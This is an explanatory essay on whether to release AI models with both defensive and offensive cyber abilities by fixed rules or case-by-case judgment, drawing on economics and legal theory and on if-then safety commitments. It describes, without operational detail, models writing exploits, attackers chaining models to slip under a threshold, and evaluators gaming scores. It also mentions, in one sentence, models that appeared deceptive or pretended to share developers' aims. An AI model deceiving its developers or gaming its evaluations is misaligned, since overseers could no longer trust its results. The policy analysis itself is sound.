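# Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment in releasing AI models that are both useful and dangerous

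## What a deployment decision is, and what makes it a rule or a judgment

A deployment decision is the choice of whether to release an AI model, to whom, and with what safeguards. For most software this is a business matter, but it becomes a public one when a model's useful abilities are also its dangerous ones, because nobody can then remove the hazard and keep all of the benefit. Developers and governments can settle the tradeoff before such a model exists, by writing down which abilities require which precautions, or they can wait to see what the model does and then weigh its benefits against its hazards. The dispute over which approach is better is much older than AI. Lawyers know it as the choice between rules and standards, and economists as the choice between rules and discretion.

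### One skill, two kinds of user

Computer security offers an unusually clear case. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be very good at finding flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asking the model to find a security vulnerability, and leaving it to work. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw, in the security-minded operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for a vulnerability in the evening and by morning had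 a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack.

Anthropic had not trained the model for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same gains make the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. The skill improved quickly. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, had already found more than 500 serious and previously unknown flaws in open-source code. But that model could rarely turn a flaw into an attack. On flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 on the same test.

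Defenders have gained a good deal from this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the firm Theorem in which Claude wrote formal proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared pieces of code that other programs rely on. Programmers usually test such libraries by fuzzing, or feeding in masses of random data and watching for crashes. A proof covers every input in its range, including those no tester would try, and a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, checked Claude's proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a Linux program on one type of processor. Other bugs may remain in the same libraries. Still,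 the benefit is durable, because as long as the real machine behaves like the modelled one, an attacker with a better AI model next year cannot cause a crash that a proof rules out.

Attackers have gained too. In early November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, though experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws vendors were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post by three NCSC specialists, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using agent software built for defensive testing. The agency said it was powered by "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell on access to a company's hosted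 model (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

The rise is real, but it does not show that releasing any particular frontier model caused it. It is better evidence about the routes by which these abilities reach attackers, each of which starts with a decision about release.

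Whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end is uncertain. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more, as they did with fuzzing tools, which also alarmed people at first. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers are careless about release. Readers might discount their optimism because they work for the company that makes the model, but the concession is harder to dismiss. David Chismon, one of the NCSC specialists, has warned of the same short-term imbalance. If both are right, much depends on the order in which people get access.

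### From refusal to open weights

A developer can withhold a model or release it in one of several ways. Most of these options keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on the developer's servers and differ in who may send requests to the model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back | What it cannot take back |
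|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Nobody | The refusal itself, at any time | The time that defenders lost |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Staff access | Weights, if a thief copies them |
| Selected users | Named partners | Partners' accounts | Flaws and exploits that partners already know |
| Filtered general access | Any customer, subject to filters on dangerous requests | Accounts, filter settings, the whole service | Exploits that users have already written |
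| Open weights | Anyone, on their own machines | Nothing of substance | Every copy |

Anthropic moved down this list in steps with Mythos Preview. Its own researchers used the model for about a month. Then, through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so they could begin securing important systems before similar abilities became widely available.

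Some of these steps are easier to reverse than others. A developer that starts with narrow access can widen it later, and one that offers a hosted service can close accounts or shut the service down. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw them, because other people hold copies and can remove the safeguards by further training. Withdrawal is imperfect for hosted models too, since a developer may not know who its users are, as the resellers in the NCSC's account show. Refusing to release a model can also do harm that a later release can't undo, because an attacker may use a flaw that defenders would have fixed months earlier with the model's help.

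Filtered general access, which looks like the obvious compromise, requires a filter to infer a user's purpose from a request. This is difficult because a defender checking whether a flaw is serious may type the same request as an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it said it might block suspicious traffic in real time. SC Media quotes the company's warning that this "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

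### Rules, standards and discretion

A legislature that wants safe roads can set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, or it can tell people to drive reasonably. The speed limit is a rule. Legislators settle its content before anyone drives, and a police officer needs to know only the car's speed to apply it. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, and its content stays open until someone applies it. A judge then considers the fog and the traffic to decide what was reasonable on that road that night. Discretion is the judge's freedom to make that decision. In a deployment decision, it is the decision-maker's freedom to weigh benefits and hazards in the case at hand.

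The same contrast applies to the flaw-finding model. "No general access to a model that produces more than fifty working exploits on the Firefox test" is a rule. It would have allowed general access to Opus 4.6 but not to Mythos Preview, and applying it would only have required counting exploits. "Release the model if the remaining risk is acceptable" is a standard. Two careful people could agree on every fact about Mythos Preview and still disagree about whether the standard allows its release.

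In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) separated when a command gets its content from how detailed that content is, two things that are often confused when rules are contrasted with judgment. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates the difference in timing with a law against water pollution. The law might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a spill, which substances those are. On Kaplow's definition, this difference in timing is all that separates a rule from a standard, and it is a matter of degree. A law with a partial list falls in between. If everybody knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of how dangerous each substance is, the vague law works almost exactly like a list.

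Similarly, an AI company's policy of releasing models only at "acceptable" risk is close to a rule if the company always decides by the same published test. If a company sets numerical limits but reinterprets them whenever a model nears them, its policy is close to a standard.

A rule can be more detailed than a case-by-case judgment. Kaplow argues that the common view of rules as crude and judgment as subtle assumes a judge with unlimited time. In practice, nobody commissions many expert studies for a negligence case over a modest sum. Tax codes, by contrast, are rules, and they draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a fair tax payment was.

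All four combinations are possible for the flaw-finding model. The fifty-exploit limit is a simple rule. A detailed rule might set different limits for browsers and power-grid software, with separate terms for vetted security firms and anonymous customers. An executive who reads a two-page summary and judges the risk acceptable is applying a standard in little detail. A panel would be applying the same standard in great detail if it spent three months on the question, using outside testers and a model of how attackers work.

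It follows that the familiar complaint about rules, that they ignore relevant differences, is really a complaint about coarse rules. It counts in favor of judgment only if the people judging will in fact look at more than a well-drafted rule would have made them look at. (Whether anyone can afford to draft such a rule before the model exists, or knows enough to, is a further question.)

Kaplow's framework needs adjusting here because, in his examples, courts decide what a standard requires after the conduct has occurred. A company judging models case by case usually decides after training but before release, which is more like deciding whether to grant a license. Kaplow notes that precision in the individual case is worth more for licenses, because the decision directly controls what happens next. This is a reason to examine each model closely before release, but not yet a reason to prefer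 judgment to rules, since applying a rule also requires someone to establish what the model can do.

### Three kinds of threshold

Most rules about AI models are thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds by what they measure.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and puts stricter duties on its provider. Developers can easily measure training compute and predict it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

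A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers a required response when a model reaches it, such as the fifty-exploit limit. Evaluators can test for ability, and it tracks danger better than training compute does, but it is still an imperfect measure of danger. The harm from a given ability depends on who has access, how quickly defenders patch, and what other models can already do.

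A risk threshold sets the level of expected or probable harm above which an activity is unacceptable. US aviation guidance, for example, sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For the flaw-finding model, a risk threshold might limit the increase in the chance that criminals use it to cause a stated amount of economic damage.

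In principle, a risk threshold is the right kind to use, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the probabilities it requires for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then making decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, which leaves much to judgment.

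People weigh a model's benefits when they choose a risk threshold, though the threshold itself does not explicitly include them. A society that badly wants electricity, for example, may accept a higher risk threshold for reactors than one that does not. Adopting a threshold therefore settles the tradeoff between benefit and harm in advance for a whole class of cases, instead of reopening it each time.

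Not every threshold is a rule. Koessler and colleagues classify "Only proceed if risk is deemed low" as a qualitative risk threshold, but someone still has to decide what "low" means for the particular model. In its 2018 AI principles, Google set a standard by promising that, where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

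A threshold can also be changed after it is set. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" for deciding which developers and models a policy covers. They advise governments to plan for changing the numbers and, if necessary, what they measure.

### Two ways to be wrong

Under any method of deciding, a developer can release a model it should have withheld or withhold one it should have released. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities its researchers had found were still unpatched. If the company had opened the model to every customer that day, attackers could have started looking for the same vulnerabilities before anyone fixed them. But the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw might still be there for someone else to find if the company had shelved the model.

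Rules make both errors predictably. The 55 mph limit forbids driving 60 on an empty road in sunshine, where 60 is safe. Lawyers call this over-inclusion. The limit also allows 55 in thick fog, where 55 is dangerous, and this is under-inclusion. Similarly, the fifty-exploit limit would hold back a model whose exploits all relied on flaws that everyone had already patched, but would pass a model that wrote only ten exploits, each of which could shut down a hospital.

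Case-by-case judgment can also lead to bad releases and bad refusals, but less predictably than a rule does. A decision-maker may misread the evidence, run short of time, or want a particular answer. A fair comparison has to count both errors for both approaches, and it is easy to bias it by comparing a good version of one approach with a bad version of the other. Bad releases are also easier to notice, because they can leave victims and an incident report. After a bad refusal, nobody knows which of the remaining bugs would have been fixed if the model had been released.

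Partial release can still block legitimate users and help malicious ones. For example, the same filter can refuse a hospital's security team and let through a criminal who keeps trying.

### When the tradeoff is fixed, and who fixes it

Whether a decision-maker fixes the tradeoff in advance is a separate question from whether the decision-maker is a company, a regulator or a court. People arguing about AI often combine the two, using "rules" to mean government regulation and "judgment" to mean leaving companies alone.

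Companies can write rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties particular capabilities to particular safeguards. It is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them. Google's 2018 principle instead let the company use its own judgment. The EU's compute threshold is a rule, while a government agency that examined each new model on its merits, as medicines regulators examine each new drug, would be exercising discretion. A court applies a standard when it asks, after an attack, whether the developer took reasonable care. Kaplow points out that his analysis of detail extends to private contracts and the internal organization of firms, so it can cover companies' rules as well as governments'.

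Keeping these questions separate helps show what a given argument supports. If the worry is that a company which profits from a release should not judge whether its own model is safe, giving the decision to an independent regulator would address it, even if the regulator had complete discretion, because the worry is about who decides. The worry that whoever decides will be under heavy pressure on the day is about timing. Changing the decision-maker may not help, because ministers and agency heads feel pressure too. When Koessler and colleagues say that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, their claim is about who should choose, and legitimacy would equally favor a regulator that judged every model separately.

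## The case for fixing the tradeoff in advance

Anyone judging a finished model can test it, and so knows things that someone writing a rule earlier could only guess. Following a rule fixed in advance means giving up that knowledge, which requires a good reason, and for a long time economists who favored rules had trouble finding one. The objection was that a sensible official can choose a good policy when the time comes, and can choose something else if circumstances turn out differently. Fischer (1988) recalls in *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* that until 1977 this objection made discretion look better than any rule. Milton Friedman had argued for monetary rules, but partly because officials know too little about when and how strongly their actions affect the economy. By that argument, better-informed officials could do without rules.

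In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that a fixed rule could do better than case-by-case judgment, even when the official making the decisions had full knowledge and good intentions. The paper was one of two that won them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

### Time inconsistency

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose society would be best off with no houses there, but once houses exist, it is worth building costly dams and levees to protect them. If people believed the government would never build the dams, they would live somewhere else. But they know that once enough of them have moved in, protecting them will be the better choice. So they build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees. Nobody has acted foolishly, including the government, but the country ends up paying to protect houses that should not be there.

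Economists call this time inconsistency. The policy that is best beforehand stops looking best once other people have acted on their expectations. Patents raise the same problem. After someone has invented a drug, it is efficient to let everybody copy it, but people would invent less if they expected the government to do this. Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would leave patents to case-by-case judgment. Governments choose a patent term in advance and accept some years of monopoly.

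Their two-period model shows where the official's calculation goes wrong. Call the government's later policy π₂, people's earlier behavior x₁, and social welfare S. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given, because it has already happened, and picks the best π₂ from there. A government choosing in advance would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁, since people act on what they expect. The late calculation therefore leaves out a term:

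(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (total effect of x₁ on S)

Discretion does as well as a rule only if one of these two effects is zero. The official gives full weight to the future and ignores only the past, which he can no longer change, so he isn't being shortsighted. Kydland and Prescott admit that such an official is hard to fault, and say the case against discretion is not that policymakers "are stupid or evil".

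Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, states the two conditions in words: expectations about government policy must shape private decisions, and those decisions must affect other people. Releasing AI models plausibly meets both. Developers decide how much to spend on safeguards long before they ask to release anything, and they can guess what they will need to get permission. If the safeguards are poor, much of the harm falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

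### A model worth releasing anyway

Suppose a developer is building a model that will bring society a benefit of 20. Without safeguards, its expected harm is 15. The developer can add safeguards during development at a cost of 3, which would cut the expected harm to 2.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20 | 20 |
| Expected harm | 15 | 2 |
| Cost of safeguards | 0 | 3 |
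| Net value to society if released | 5 | 15 |
| Net value to society if refused | 0 | −3 |

A regulator who judges the finished model on its merits will release it even without safeguards, because 5 is better than nothing. The developer anticipates this and never spends the 3 on safeguards, so society gets 5 instead of 15.

Now suppose the regulator has said it will refuse any such model without safeguards, and the developer believes it. If release is worth 12 to the developer, it will pay 3 for safeguards and keep the other 9, and society gets the full 15. If release is worth only 2, the developer will drop the model, and society loses even the 5. So the rule helps only when release is worth more than 3 to the developer, which seems a safe assumption for a leading company's main product.

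An imperfect commitment can still lead the developer to build the safeguards, because the developer does not have to be certain of a refusal. If it thinks the chance of refusal is p, skipping the safeguards saves 3 but carries an expected loss of 12p, so it will build them whenever p is above one in four.

The problem also depends on the model being useful. If the unprotected model's expected harm were 25, a regulator with complete discretion would reject it, and the developer, knowing that, would add the safeguards without any rule. Time inconsistency is a problem when a dangerous model is useful enough to be approved even without safeguards, so it is a particular worry for models whose benefits and hazards come from the same abilities.

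A regulator might also send the model back and demand safeguards before release. This is the best reply to the example, but whether it succeeds depends on how long the work takes. If the delay reduces the benefit to society by D, sending the model back yields 15 − D, which is better than releasing it at once only when D is below 10. Case-by-case judgment should lose little when a developer can add a filter in a few weeks. But if the missing safeguard takes a year or more, the regulator may prefer to release the model as it is, and the developer will know this.

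### The wise regulator

Even a wiser regulator, judging the case on the day of the decision, would release the unprotected model, although a fixed rule would have required refusal. Refusing at that point would give up a gain of 5 and would not put the missing safeguards in place.

A regulator who looks beyond the case at hand can do better. The regulator loses 5 by refusing one unprotected model but gains 10 from every later model that arrives with safeguards as a result. Stokey reports that economists established early on that a policymaker's wish to protect a reputation can produce the good outcome without a binding rule, if the same situation keeps recurring and everyone is patient enough.

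This does limit the argument for rules, but it supports case-by-case judgment less than it may seem to. A regulator who rejects a model worth 5 for the sake of later models is no longer judging that model on its merits, and is in effect following an unwritten rule.

Reputation also depends on who holds the job next. Stokey considers a government that changes at random between a farsighted type and a shortsighted one. The farsighted type suffers even while in office, because people act on the expectation that the other type will return. If shortsighted governments are common enough, a simple rule is worth having, because it restrains them a great deal and does little harm to a farsighted one. Agency heads and chief executives also change, so developers planning two years ahead must guess who will judge their models.

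### Rules for people one does not fully trust

Time inconsistency is a problem even for officials who make no mistakes, but the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer starts from the more familiar worry that officials do make them. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he imagines a police officer who may not conduct electronic surveillance without a court order, except in certain emergencies. The officer concludes, perhaps correctly, that listening in without an order would stop a dangerous criminal and lead to no abuse. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer make another exception. The issue is who has the power to revise the rule, and an officer who may set it aside whenever that seems best has that power.

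On this view, a rule is a way of allocating power. It will produce some bad results that someone free to judge each case would have avoided, but that person will also see exceptions where there are none. Schauer asks whether it would be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. A critic could truthfully say that good judgment would have avoided each of the six, but that would not be a reason to switch to the procedure that makes ten.

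This gives a second answer to the objection about the wise decision-maker. Even if a person should always do what she thinks best, all things considered, whoever designs her job should also do what he thinks best. If he expects her to make more mistakes when free than when constrained, he should constrain her. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority, meaning that it can be reasonable to impose a rule on someone even when it would be unreasonable for her to follow it. A decision-maker may also bind herself to a rule in advance, as Ulysses had himself bound before he reached the Sirens, because she suspects that she underestimates her own errors.

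Schauer's numbers are invented, and he doesn't claim that the comparison always favors rules. He has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate official error and overlook the harm officials do by holding back. How far pressure distorts officials' judgment is an empirical question, and the US drug regulator's emergency authorizations are better evidence on it than an imaginary police officer.

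The people who decide whether to release an AI model have obvious reasons to favor release. An executive may hold stock in the company, and a rival may have launched a competing model that week. Koessler and colleagues argue for setting the acceptable level of risk in advance, partly because this prevents motivated reasoning about it. A company can more easily say that a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is too high before it has a finished product that carries that risk. They add that a threshold helps ensure companies act on their risk estimates and makes spending on safety more consistent. In other industries, companies commonly estimate a risk, compare it with the threshold, add safety measures if it is too high, and estimate again.

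A fixed threshold does not remove the temptation altogether. Koessler and colleagues concede that it may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. An executive who can no longer argue that a risk is tolerable can still argue that it is small. The threshold is probably still an improvement, because outside experts can use evidence to challenge an estimate, while they may have no way to settle what is tolerable. But the improvement is smaller than it sounds, and it depends on someone outside the company seeing the estimate.

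### If-then commitments

These arguments entered AI policy mainly through a proposal from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to say what level of dangerous ability their current protections could handle, how they would catch early warning signs, and whether they were prepared to pause if a model passed the limit before the protections improved. METR also wanted safeguards against rushed or opaque changes to the policy itself, which suggests that it expected developers to be tempted to loosen their limits. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind a week earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that the policy's most notable feature is perhaps its commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever the company's safety procedures fall behind.

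Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explained the general idea most fully. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with a delay if they are not. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

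His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of building and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

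Such a rule leaves developers alone until the danger appears. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses the flood plain to show that a rule can prescribe either the same action whatever happens ("no flood relief, period") or different actions for different circumstances, so long as someone has specified them beforehand. Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were a good compromise because they depend on the danger appearing. People who expect dangerous models soon could support one because they would expect it to bring safeguards soon, while people who expect such models much later, or never, would expect it to require little more than some testing.

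According to *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others recommended if-then commitments in *Science* in 2024. Also in 2024, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described a proposal for a "blueprint" that would match policy responses to possible developments, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm.

Much of Karnofsky's case is that early notice gives companies time to prepare. Dangerous abilities might emerge quickly, while important safeguards take a long time to develop. Protecting a model's weights, for example, requires many separate practices, and a weakness in one can undo the rest. A company that expects to reach a threshold by a certain date can work backward from it and hire accordingly. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a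 reasonable chance of meeting its next safeguard level in time. That is the company's own account, but it describes the behavior the worked example requires, in which people spend money on safeguards because they expect a refusal without them.

A vague standard gives weaker notice of what is allowed. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes a manufacturer who wants to put a by-product in a landfill near people's homes. If the law allows disposal "where reasonable", the manufacturer has to study the health risks, the neighborhood and the alternatives, and then predict how a court will judge them. Learning even a moderately complex rule would probably take less work. Korobkin adds that a standard can be even easier to follow if it requires only what others in the business do. For AI companies, such a standard would be convenient but rather dangerous, since they could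 all lower their precautions together and still meet it.

Competition is another reason to publish the terms early. A developer will pay for safeguards more willingly if it knows that its competitors must pay too. Under case-by-case judgment, no developer could be sure in advance that a regulator would treat similar models alike, even if it would. Karnofsky hoped that common requirements would create a "race to the top", in which companies competed to build strong safeguards because they could not release powerful models without them. He did not expect voluntary commitments to achieve this for long, because he thought companies would race toward large commercial opportunities anyway. The commitments would therefore eventually need the support of regulation and probably international coordination.

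A rule is also easier to enforce if people can see when someone breaks it. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules for this reason and wanted them to be slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress might pass economic rules that took effect only after two years. A two-year delay would be hard to accept in AI, where Mythos Preview came only two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and was far better at writing exploits.

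A cruder rule can be the better choice if people can more easily see whether it is being followed. Stokey discusses a result by the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, in which a central bank that wants low inflation can either fix the exchange rate, which everybody can observe, or set the growth of the money supply, which in their model the public can only infer from later inflation. A bank that can bind itself should use whichever controls inflation more tightly, but one that can't should prefer the exchange rate even if it controls inflation somewhat less well, because people can tell at once whether the bank has kept its word. Capability thresholds have a similar advantage over risk thresholds, since an outside tester with access to a model can count the exploits it produces but can't directly observe the probability of a disaster.

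Some defenders of fixed commitments think that without them people get used to danger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 post, proposes that companies behave as if they had written such commitments several years earlier. It supposes that people in 2020 would have agreed to pause if a model appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause. But a line drawn in 2020 may have been in the wrong place, and people may have changed their minds because they had learned something. The history fits both readings, and because the commitment was never written down, nobody had to explain at the time why crossing the line was acceptable.

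Others made their case in 2026, when Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. Some critics said that employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Those people had acted on an expectation about a later decision, as the people who built on the flood plain did, but their expectation turned out to be wrong. The critics also objected that a promise is not really a promise if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. Anyone who has seen one commitment dropped is likely to trust the next one less, and in the worked example a developer that puts the chance of refusal below one in four does not build the safeguards.

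## The case for deciding model by model

Karnofsky, who in 2024 had made the fullest case for commitments to pause, was later among those who wanted Anthropic to drop its own. He joined the company full-time in January 2025, led the work on its new policy, and defended the change in February 2026, speaking for himself. He still agreed that a company free to choose may talk itself into the wrong choice. But he now thought that good commitments were harder to write than he had expected, and that a bad one could make even a careful company behave worse. Lawyers have long made similar points about rules in general.

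### Over- and under-inclusion

The fifty-exploit limit on general access is meant to keep attackers from getting a powerful tool, but it is over-inclusive because it also denies that tool to people it is supposed to protect. For example, a hospital may have old scanners whose manufacturer no longer fixes their software. A model that scores 181 could find the flaws in that software and help the hospital's small security team protect the machines. The hospital can't get the model under the rule, because access depends only on the number of exploits.

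An attacker might combine three weaker models. The first finds flaws well but, like Claude Opus 4.6, can rarely turn one into an attack. The second writes good exploits once someone has described the flaw, and the third is good at moving through a network. If each scores below fifty on its own, the rule allows general access to all three. The rule is then under-inclusive, because a short program that passes work between the models might do what it was meant to prevent. The example is invented but plausible, since the attackers that the NCSC described in November 2026 were already running cheap open models inside agent software.

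A fixed line can also change behavior for the worse. Korobkin imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels at night. A self-interested reveler can play his stereo at 99 decibels, six inches from a sleeping neighbor, even if he could easily have worn headphones. People who want to make as much noise as the law allows will go right up to the limit. In the same way, a developer could adjust a model until it scored 49, just under the cutoff.

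In Korobkin's analysis, a crude rule works well enough when the cases are much alike, or when the conduct it wrongly forbids has little value and the conduct it wrongly allows does little damage. A ban on leaving any garbage in a park, for example, covers harmless biodegradable scraps, but picnickers can easily take them home. Models that are both useful and dangerous meet none of these conditions. Korobkin also thinks standards are better where cases are rare and varied, or where technology keeps changing the right answer. A safety device may be too expensive to require one year and cheap the next, so a rule about that device will be wrong in one of the two years, while a standard that requires whatever precautions are worth their cost will be right in both.

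This seems to suit frontier models, which are few, differ from one another and improve quickly. But the two examples do not count against every rule. A more detailed rule could give vetted hospitals access and require evaluators to test a model together with other available models. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with blocks on high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant blocks, for a small number of trusted partners. The company made that choice for a particular model, but a rule could have required the same arrangement. A case-by-case judge might also miss the combined attack tool, since the three models would probably come up for decision separately.

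Even a well-drafted rule cannot cover a danger that nobody thought to include. The release of Mythos Preview is close to an example. In the model's system card, which reports its test results, Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release. The risk assessment under the policy dealt with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic used its own judgment and restricted access anyway, because of what the model could do to browsers and operating systems.

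Still, a company can be more cautious than its rule requires. Under-inclusion is therefore a reason to keep some judgment alongside rules, but only a weak reason to abolish them. Over-inclusion is harder to fix this way, because someone would need the power to release a model that the rule forbids, which is the power defenders of rules most want to take away.

Standards can also produce the wrong result. Korobkin points out that whoever applies one may make mistakes or pursue a private agenda, and that such errors are harder to spot and correct than errors in applying a rule. He also describes experiments in which people read the facts of a lawsuit and played either the plaintiff or the defendant. Each group thought the facts favored its own side. An executive deciding whether the risk of the company's own model is "acceptable" is in a similar position.

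### Hidden discretion

In *Problems with Rules*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1995) discusses three attacks on deciding by rule. Critics say that rules are too conservative, that they are too crude for the variety of human affairs, and that they are not what they appear to be, because interpreting them requires controversial moral and political choices.

If the last criticism is right, a rule may hide discretion rather than remove it. Suppose a law sets a long minimum sentence for some crime. The judge can no longer be lenient, but a prosecutor who finds the sentence too harsh can charge a lesser offense, and seldom has to explain why. The fifty-exploit rule leaves similar choices open. Somebody has to decide what counts as a working exploit, how many attempts the model gets, and which tools it may use. If a score of 51 would seriously harm the company, the people making these choices will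 know which answer their colleagues want. (Karnofsky felt this kind of pressure at Anthropic, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.) An executive who openly argues that a model's benefits justify its risks gives outsiders much more to dispute than a reported score of 49 does.

This is a serious problem, but hidden discretion is usually narrower than open discretion. Evaluators might lower a score from 60 to 49 by choosing a favorable test, but they could hardly lower a score of 181 that far. An outside tester using a published procedure would have even less discretion.

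Sunstein also sees advantages in rules, especially that people who disagree about much else can agree on what a rule requires. But he wants law to leave room for reasoning from one case to the next, and for officials and citizens to soften rules where they would be too harsh. He also favors rules that establish who holds a right but let people bargain over the outcome. Bargaining helps less with AI models, because the potential victims of an attack are too numerous and scattered to negotiate with a developer.

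Eleven years later, in *Problems with Minimalism*, Sunstein (2006) criticized judges who prefer narrow rulings tied to particular facts. He argued that such rulings leave much of the work of deciding to other people and may lead to more errors, and he concluded that a general preference for them is no more defensible than a general preference for rules. Schauer adds that a concrete case can distort lawmaking when later cases are unlike it. For example, a regulator whose first hard decision concerned Mythos Preview might apply what it learned about browser exploits to a model whose danger is in biology.

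### Karnofsky against rigid commitments

Karnofsky thinks a safety policy should seek "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He says he holds this view because he thinks a policy that demands huge sacrifices for modest gains in safety will end up reducing risk less, not because he values business goals for their own sake. Other people, as he describes them, want companies to make the strictest promises possible because they do not value business goals and do not trust companies.

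He then argues that a commitment can fail in a way that a loose policy does not. It guards against bad decisions later if its writers foresee the situation correctly, but if they don't, it makes it harder to do the right thing. The less confident they are that they can write a good commitment, the more they should worry about being stuck with a bad one.

How confident must they be? Take again the developer whose model brings a benefit of 20 and an expected harm of 15, which the right safeguards, at a cost of 3, would cut to 2. Suppose a rule must name the safeguards years ahead, and has a probability *q* of naming the right ones. If it names the wrong ones, the developer spends 3 on something useless and has no time for anything else, so society gets 20 − 15 − 3 = 2. If it names the right ones, society gets 15. The expected value of the rule is

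15*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 13*q*

Without a rule, a careless developer adds no safeguards, and society gets 5. The rule does better than this whenever *q* is above 3/13, or about 23 percent, so even a rather poor rule is worth having. A careful developer without a rule would watch the model develop and choose the right safeguards, and society would get 15. The rule can never improve on that, and on average it gives society 13(1 − *q*) less. If half of all developers are careful and a regulator can't tell which, a common rule does better than no rule only when *q* is above 8/13, or about 62 percent.

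The argument depends at least as much on the developer as on the rule. Karnofsky had in mind a company where many people are trying hard to reduce risk, and he said that Anthropic was such a company. He may be right, but he works there, and a policy for the whole industry can't assume that every developer is like that.

He expects rigid commitments to do damage. Safety staff do much of the work these policies create, which can take them away from more important problems. People who find a requirement unreasonable may focus on satisfying its wording rather than its purpose. He also fears that if safety policies overreach, many people will come to dislike them and the cause of safety in general.

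Anthropic's policy had required strong defenses against jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Meeting this goal took cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have protected its models as well without something very much like the policy, though he is unsure the goal deserved so much effort.

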